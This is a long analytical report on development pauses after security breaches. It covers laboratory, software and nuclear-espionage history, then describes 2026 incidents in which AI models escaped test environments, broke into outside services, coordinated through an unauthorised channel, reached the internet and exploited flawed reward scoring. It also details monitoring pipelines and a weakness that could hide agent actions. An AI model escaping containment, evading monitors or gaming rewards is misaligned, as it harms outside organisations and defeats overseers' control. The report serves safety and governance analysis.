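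Skvorak's order suspended "most or much" of the laboratory's research, a spokeswoman said in Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*, but animal studies already under way continued. She expected the suspension to last up to three months, but it lasted almost four. The cost of the lost research time is unclear.

Staff searched 335 freezers and refrigerators and found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. Most had belonged to researchers who had retired or left, and some samples dated from the Korean War. The laboratory destroyed about half and added the useful ones to its database.

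None of the roughly 70,000 listed items was missing. That can't rule out an earlier theft of unlisted material, since there was no record of it. The Army's other four centres found no discrepancies in their spot checks, and they did not have to do a full count.

Similar laboratories have also stopped work without any suspicion of theft. In September 2015 the Army secretary suspended operations at four military laboratories during an inquiry into accidental shipments of live anthrax (Baldor, 2015, *Army suspends operations at labs due to anthrax probe*). In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted research at Fort Detrick over safety lapses. The laboratory said that no dangerous material had been found outside authorised areas (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab’s Disease Research*).

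### Microsoft stops writing Windows

In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. The worms attacked Microsoft's customers and did not steal the company's secrets, but they damaged its reputation.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees to tell them that security was now a top priority (Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*). In February the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system. It planned to stop for one month (Cherry, 2002, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*), but more than 8,500 engineers put their work on hold for two months to search millions of lines of existing code for flaws (InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*).

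Microsoft spent more than $100 million on security in the first half of 2002, and Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, attributes most of that to the halt. A timeline in eWeek shows that the company delayed the server system in March. Microsoft released it in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

The stop made sense because Microsoft would otherwise have built new features on code with unknown flaws. Development resumed after the review, and in 2004 Microsoft made security checks compulsory in developing most of its software. The checks came too late to protect customers from another major worm, Blaster, in August 2003.

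In October 2000 Microsoft had disclosed a breach that looked more like a theft, in which hackers got into its network and saw the source code of a product still in development. Microsoft said the hackers had not altered the code, and it did not halt development. The worms took nothing from Microsoft but led to a much larger interruption.

### The pause in gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other germ new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Researchers do this to learn how dangerous viruses might evolve in nature, but an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic.

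In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). On 17 October the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) gives that year's accidents as the reason. The best-known accidents had happened in other kinds of work, but the government paused the experiments it feared most.

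The pause was narrow. It blocked new funding and stopped work under government contracts, but it was voluntary for research already under way on grants. Monitoring of natural flu viruses could continue, and agency heads could exempt experiments that were urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials first identified 18 projects that might be affected, while Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* later gave the number as 21. Shea's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (2014) reports that the main institute funding such research had awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year.

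The government planned to finish its review in 12 months, but the pause could not end until there was a new policy. Its advisers commissioned a 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits and did not complete their recommendations until June 2016. White House guidance followed in January 2017. The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when HHS published its rules for reviewing proposals (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)).

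No reliable figure exists for how much the pause set back research. Shea warned that researchers might leave the field or the work might move to countries with looser rules. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the microbiologist Paul Duprex said colleagues' work had been on hold and they had spent a lot of time justifying it. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka said his team would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause.

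Critics doubted that the new rules were strong enough. One rule required researchers to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that researchers could always pass this test by asking whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, since only the dangerous experiment can answer that. Tom Inglesby, who heads a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to see the rules working before the pause ended.

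A second pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that he implied such research might have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, and the laboratory theory usually involves an accident rather than a theft.

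The new policy came out on 28 July 2026 and banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the National Institutes of Health wrote its own requirements (NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The ban has in effect cancelled the paused research that it covers.

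Shea notes that between 2001 and 2014 the US government used guidelines and case-by-case reviews, but never a funding moratorium, to address fears that malicious people might exploit biological research.

### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He later ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. His espionage became known while the United States was debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the plutonium bomb.

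| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 30 October 1949 | Scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission oppose a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb |
| 24 January 1950 | Fuchs confesses to a British security officer |
| 31 January 1950 | President Truman tells the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 2 February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs |
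| 24 February 1950 | The Pentagon asks Truman for an all-out programme |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman makes the work a matter of the highest urgency and orders preparations for production |

Historians disagree about how much the espionage influenced these decisions. Those who think it played a small role in January point out that the Soviet test had started the debate months before Fuchs confessed. By late January the Pentagon, the secretary of state and influential members of Congress all wanted to go ahead. Truman decided in a meeting of about seven minutes, after asking his advisers whether the Russians could build such a bomb. Some officials in Washington had already heard about the confession, but it isn't clear that Truman had.

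The January order was also fairly limited. Warner Schilling, a political scientist who studied the decision in 1961, saw it as a compromise that committed Truman to as little as possible. Truman told scientists to find out whether the bomb would work but did not order anyone to produce it.

Those who give the espionage a larger role have stronger evidence for the March decision. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946 and had helped invent a way to ignite one. Two weeks after his arrest, General Herbert Loper argued in a Pentagon memorandum that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. About a week later, the Pentagon requested an all-out programme, and Truman largely accepted the request.

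The espionage probably mattered indirectly in January too. If stolen designs helped the Soviet Union test its bomb earlier, they also brought forward the American debate, whether or not anyone in Washington knew about the theft.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme mostly fall between one and two years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three other suspected spies had together saved it at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later estimated one to two years. In 1951, two years after testing a copy of the American design, Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own. This suggests they could have built a bomb fairly soon without the theft. The saving may have been smaller still, because the programme was short of uranium and couldn't have used a finished design until it had made enough plutonium.

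Fuchs probably helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme much less than Loper feared. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that the ideas Fuchs knew were of little use, because the early American design did not work. The United States therefore seems to have sped up its own programme partly because it feared a Soviet gain that had not happened.

It is also hard to say how much time Truman's March order saved. Los Alamos moved to a six-day week, and the government later built new reactors to make bomb materials. But the first full test, in November 1952, depended on a new design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in early 1951. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, would probably have increased weapons spending in any case.

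*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that important ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would therefore stay close behind, and the leading project would have very little time for safety research at the end. Ord concludes that developers should not put off that research until powerful AI is almost ready.

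### What the Fuchs case cost Britain

The United States also reacted by keeping secrets from Britain, its wartime partner in building the bomb. Congress ended most of the cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946. It was still considering the act when the public learned that Alan Nunn May, another British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union. A limited exchange of information resumed in 1948.

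By late 1949 the British and American governments were discussing a much closer partnership, in which Britain would receive some American-made bombs and send scientists to work in the United States. The talks were already difficult, and they collapsed after Fuchs's arrest gave American officials a new reason to distrust British security.

The British kept working on their own bomb, even though Fuchs had been one of their leading experts. They tested it in October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1957. Full cooperation with the United States returned only with an agreement in July 1958. The espionage had helped prevent sharing for another eight years, and Britain spent some of that time solving problems that the Americans had already solved.

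### How well the two explanations fit

The four stops fit the first explanation well, though for different reasons. Fort Detrick didn't know what was in its freezers. Microsoft and the gain-of-function funders thought carrying on was dangerous. Los Alamos had both problems, so it is a poor guide to what missing disks alone would have done.

The explanation also correctly predicts several cases where theft did not stop development. The United States kept building the F-35 after hackers copied data on it, and Google kept developing AI chips after Linwei Ding took its files. After the suspected theft of the W-88 warhead design, the energy secretary halted classified computing in 1999, but only for about two weeks of security work.

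Vault 7 is harder to explain. The CIA could not tell how much it had lost, yet nothing public shows that it stopped developing hacking tools. It may have stopped in secret. If it didn't, then not knowing what was lost isn't always enough to stop work.

Authority probably matters too, because each stop was ordered by someone who already controlled the work or its funding and didn't have to pass a law or persuade a competitor. Those who ordered stops in government laboratories and research also protected the work they considered most urgent. Los Alamos exempted critical weapons work, Fort Detrick continued its animal studies, and the gain-of-function pause allowed exceptions for national security.

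The evidence that breaches speed programmes up is much weaker. Fuchs is the only strong case, and his confession came after the Soviet Union had already shown it could build a bomb. The F-35 and W-88 thefts did not obviously speed up American work. In both cases the United States may have thought its lead was still safe. That would mean a theft speeds up the victim's programme mainly when the rival is already close, but one case from 1950 can't establish a rule.

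### Has a theft alone ended a programme?

There is no clear, publicly known case of theft alone ending the development of a strategic technology. Canada's government cancelled the Avro Arrow fighter in 1959 mainly because of its cost and the growing importance of missiles, though the aircraft is sometimes mentioned as an example because of later claims that a Soviet spy had worked inside the company.

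Operation Ivy Bells is a closer example of a breach stopping a programme. In the 1970s American submarines tapped a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the National Security Agency, sold the secret to the Soviet Union in 1980, and Soviet forces removed the device the following year. The tap was useless once the Soviet Union knew about it, whereas a bomb or an aircraft still works after a rival has copied it. The United States continued to tap cables elsewhere.

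A theft can also make a product much less profitable. In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel obtained control software from an employee of its US supplier, American Superconductor, and stopped buying from the company. According to the Justice Department, the supplier lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. It survived and kept developing power technology, but with far less money.

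## Pauses at AI companies after the security incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after containment failures in which their own models broke into other organisations' computers. Meta's suspension of work with a data supplier was the only reported stop that followed an outside hack.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
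| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Hugging Face intrusion, Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and some internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | From late July, over by 31 August | Models got into real systems |
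| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some for longer | The same |
| Anthropic | Start of its next model's pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of weights and alignment, no incident |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, the models used a software flaw to get out of an environment meant to be isolated. They broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

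OpenAI first stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, halting runs in its research computing clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume, much as Los Alamos had done in 2004.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. If the tasks involve using a computer, the model takes real actions during training, so it can cause some of the same trouble as in a cyber test. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI made the pause public on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

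OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the intrusion and Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

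It's therefore hard to say how much of the August slowdown the intrusion caused. The link is clearest for the two-week pause. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had stopped this training after the intrusion to harden its systems. It held back its largest run for longer, until 28 August, while it set stricter requirements for that run's training environment. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

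### What OpenAI changed before restarting

OpenAI put stronger barriers around any task that runs code written by a model. It redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one task or service would not be enough to reach the internet, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

It also expanded its monitoring. Before July, the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. The system works in three steps:

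1. Software checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

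An agent could keep working for about an hour after OpenAI's monitoring system first detects it. The system also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. This burden lasts as long as OpenAI monitors its models, so it could eventually exceed that of the two-week pause.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would repeat the attack. It ran the tests without its usual production safeguards, gave the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong, and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The results support OpenAI's decision to continue with Astra, but a model may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

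### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training gained limited internet access. It reached an outside chatbot (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). OpenAI urgently stopped training and evaluating its most capable models (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

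This pause was slightly shorter than the first but covered more of the work. OpenAI used it to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its own research environments. After July, the company had kept a few services that gave limited internet access for purposes such as logging and checking identities. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and said that none had given the agents a trivially easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. In August, it had described its new network controls as designed to withstand a single break-in, but its own agents got past them a few weeks later. The first pause had not been long enough to find these weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had raised the possibility on 10 August that a temporary pause would not be enough.

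OpenAI resumed training with its most capable models cut off from the internet, and plans to keep them offline until it has adequate safeguards. It has also built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This should make it much faster to carry out a decision to stop, but a person may still need time to decide.

Outsiders have checked only part of this work. On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity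 by its agents.

### The shelved Astra successor

In late September, during the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had done worse than Astra in safety tests and, according to Reuters' account of the story, did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

The reported reason for the decision was the test results, so it doesn't count as a response to a breach, although the timing suggests a connection with the September incident. It may not be a pause either, because a company can shelve a model without intending to release it later. The decision shows that a newer model can be harder to keep within limits than the one before it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model.

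### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills since February 2025, often with outside partners. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during these tests. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

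Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models in late July and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are sets of tasks and tools, with a way of scoring the results, in which a model practises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described the pauses and what the company had changed. The cyber tests and most of the training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still paused until they had a manual review or better monitoring.

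The company had relied mainly on setting up each test environment correctly. It then added software that detects a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert may be the most important part. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that blocking an attempt is not enough, because every attempt is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

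ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the new rules for outside testers. By default, they must run cyber tests without internet access and confirm before each evaluation that the environment is isolated. They must also check that each task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is none. In July, Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did, which may have made them less likely to treat the systems they saw as real.

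Some of the largest interruptions at Anthropic came before the incidents:

- In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began exploiting flaws in how its work was scored.
- In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.
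- Also in April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic's chronology places the engineers' move in the spring, although ITPro presented it as a response to the July incidents. The company worried that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. The freeze stopped changes to the environments but not training itself, so it was closer to maintenance than to a pause in development.

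### A delay to protect the weights

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The announcement came in a sequel to Amodei's September essay urging a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay was not due to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

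This kind of delay can protect a model's weights in a way that a pause after a theft cannot, because the weights don't exist until the developer trains the model.

Outsiders have little way to check that the delay happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. But the company had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share listing, filed on 26 October, and said it was to protect its weights from theft. The critic accepts that some date moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

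Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, so the rule could be hard to enforce even inside the company.

### Fable 5 and Mercor

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after an export-control letter from the US government. Export controls can cut off customers' access to a finished model without preventing its developer from training the next one. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August, when Anthropic exempted them from its new rules for cyber tests. The withdrawal is the only stop described here that a government initiated. In August, OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra and, according to a White House official, voluntarily informed the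 administration.

Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor, the supplier of human feedback whose hack also helped outsiders find Mythos Preview. This pause is more relevant to theft because such a supplier may hold the questions and marking instructions that a developer uses in training, and a rival could learn a lot about the developer's methods from them.

Suspending a supplier makes sense even after a theft, because it prevents further leaks during the investigation. The developer can keep training its models, though a model could be delayed if no other supplier can do the work. If the reports are right, the hack led Meta to stop sharing work with one company, which is much less than a pause in developing a frontier model.

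### What the companies had promised

Several AI companies had promised in writing to stop development if a model developed dangerous capabilities before they had suitable protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common part of such policies. These conditions depend mainly on what a model can do, so a theft or an escape doesn't necessarily trigger them.

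OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the Critical level, it must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 version also required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

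OpenAI slowed Astra when it first suspected that the model might be at the Critical level, which is evidence that the promise had some effect. But on 18 August it was still running the Astra training and evaluations that met its strictest security requirements, while many others were on hold.

OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Because it made both judgements at once, it never had to decide publicly whether its own rules required a full halt. An internal group advises on these questions, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

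In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

Even so, Anthropic paused some training that summer and delayed its next model in the autumn without waiting for its rivals, so a company can evidently stop without a written promise. But under the old promise, outsiders could have compared Anthropic's behaviour with a standard set in advance. The November delay ends when Anthropic decides its security and alignment are good enough.

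### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI's two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, and neither stopped all work. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing that it would slow the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

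Anthropic's summer pause seems to have been smaller still, according to the LessWrong commentary on the company's alignment problems, though Anthropic didn't disclose how much of its training used the paused environments. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, while it was holding back its next pretraining run.

The companies describe their losses as serious. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said it had accepted a competitive loss by pausing in September (РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026)). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies have a reason to exaggerate these losses, and none has published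 enough information to calculate them.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the essay was in the news. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic also held back a model without any breach. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic lost more through that decision than AI companies lost through all the pauses after the summer's incidents. But his estimate comes from inside the company, and a model held back from the public can still help its developer's own staff.

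The evidence shows only that both companies stopped activities that had become visibly dangerous, within their own systems and for days or weeks. OpenAI did so twice, and it stopped more of its work the second time, although that incident was much less harmful. Neither company has yet shown what it would do if fixing the problem took a year and a rival was about to overtake it.

### Whether rivals slowed too

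The pauses don't appear to have been coordinated. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed a pause of its own that had lasted several weeks, so it was probably under way when the company made that claim. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) directly compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

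One company's pause did not stop others from releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that halted OpenAI's training, though Anthropic may not have known about the halt. Chinese developers also kept releasing models.

Executives and staff at the leading companies have called for a general slowdown, and all the frontier developers have joined a public letter on "pacing". Each company would find it easier to slow down if its competitors did the same. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers should prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that companies do not lose business by being careful.

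OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a maximum capability and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better. One measure of capability he proposes is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

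OpenAI published the logarithm of this number for its models, measured on a sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects that new capabilities could appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, and he is not proposing that range as the limit.

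A shared limit based on perplexity would be hard to apply. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't comparable unless they all test on the same text. A company could also make a model much more capable through later training without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures with common rules on testing and transparency. Exame stresses that his essay announced no agreement between companies.

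## What to expect if frontier model weights are stolen

Someone who steals frontier weights gets a working product. Soviet physicists who had a description of the plutonium bomb still had to make the plutonium, and Fujian Jinhua still needed American machines to make memory chips. A thief with a model's weights needs only the software and enough chips to run the model, and doesn't have to understand how the developer trained it.

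The closest comparison is stolen hacking tools, which are also files that work immediately. But software makers can stop a hacking tool from working on updated computers by fixing the flaws it exploits. An AI developer can't recall or disable a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password.

Stolen weights lose value to a competitor as newer models appear, but they don't become less dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon today, a stolen copy will still be able to in five years.

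### The Llama leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so removing one copy does little to stop it from spreading.

Meta asked websites to take down copies of the leaked weights but kept giving the models to approved researchers. By 10 March a programmer had written software to run the smallest version on a laptop. Two US senators complained to Meta in June, but no sanctions or pause followed. In July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially. The leak may have made secrecy seem pointless, but Meta already favoured openness, so it's hard to say whether the leak influenced the decision.

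The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted a compressed version of a model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and jokingly suggested that the poster credit the company.

These leaks show how fast weights spread once they are public, but they are a poor guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to a theft. Both companies depend on selling access to weights they keep private, whereas Meta and Mistral gave away many of their models.

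### What the Fireworks intruders reached

The intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are closer to an ordinary theft. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. At first it said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, according to the timeline in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). It acknowledged that incomplete model weights had been accessed only on 9 November, almost five weeks after discovering the misuse.

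"Incomplete" could mean a model whose training is unfinished, which can still run, or part of a finished model's file, which may be useless. Accounts also differ on when the intruder got the weights. David ties them to the first intrusion, while Inc. Russia lists weights among the data exposed in the second, on 24 October. Claims Journal reports that the second intrusion exposed tens of thousands of files.

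The visible harm came from other data. Uber told almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal details. The intruder used valid credentials, so Uber's alerts never went off. Cursor, a coding company, had given Fireworks an access key that opened a store of records containing more credentials. Someone used those to put a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all the customers' incidents.

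Fireworks called in outside investigators and informed law enforcement. Greig reports that Notion, another customer, disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. A frontier developer that keeps weights on another company's computers could likewise end the relationship after a breach, but it could not recover what the intruder had already copied. It might wait weeks to learn what that was.

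### What East Germany gained by spying

Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) is one of the few studies to measure how much a thief gains. It uses a surviving database from East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which recorded the information informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson matched this information to industries and compared it with later changes in the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity (how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment).

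The productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries where the East received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. The result held up when they accounted for other ways technology could have reached the East. But spies may have concentrated on industries that were already likely to improve, so the estimate may overstate the effect of the spying.

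Most of the benefit came from relatively few pieces of high-quality information, and industries closer to the West German level gained the most. Both findings suggest that stolen weights would be valuable to Chinese developers, who are already close to the American frontier. The study probably understates how quickly a thief could benefit from weights, because East German factories needed time and skill to turn documents into products. The study also shows that a country can steal successfully for 20 years and remain far behind.

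### How much a thief could gain today

Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast script that argues for tighter chip controls. If a Chinese developer stole the best released American model today, it would skip at most six and a half months of work. If both countries kept up their present pace, the developer's own models would probably be as good as the stolen one by next summer.

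Time spent copying the file reduces the thief's gain. If a limit on outgoing traffic stretched the theft over 200 days, the thief would gain nothing, because 200 days is slightly longer than the gap.

Stealing an unreleased model would gain a thief more time. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, so someone who stole it in February would have gained about four months on top of the usual gap, or ten and a half in total. The Cipher Brief article argues that unreleased models are the main risk for a similar reason. The size of the gain is uncertain, because other estimates of the usual gap range from three months to possibly nine.

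The thief could also use the stolen model to train its next one, a technique called distillation. It could query the model without limit, read reasoning that the developer normally hides and see the probability of every possible token. However, Chinese developers already learn a lot by distilling American models through ordinary accounts. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Stolen weights would therefore help a company less if it already distils.

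A stolen model that helps with AI research could speed up the thief's work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the fictional scenario that Dean's security forecast accompanies, supposes that China could do research almost 50% faster with a stolen American model from early 2026. Over six and a half months, that would produce about 3.3 extra months of progress in training methods. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from methods and the rest from computing power, so the overall gain would be around 1.6 months. The gain would be smaller if the thief's own models were already helping its researchers.

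### How many chips the thief would need

Developers rarely publish the details needed to calculate how many chips a stolen model would require, so these numbers are illustrative. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, 16 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold the model and leave about 250 gigabytes for conversations in progress.

Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, since large models often use only part of their weights at a time. Each parameter requires about two calculations per token, so each token requires about 200 billion. An H200 can do about 1,000 trillion calculations per second. If it reaches 10% of that in practice, it produces about 500 tokens per second.

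| Use | Tokens per second | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, just to hold the weights | Up to 8,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 AI agents at 50 tokens per second each | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| A chatbot giving 100 million people 7,500 tokens a day | 8.7 million | About 17,000, more at busy times |

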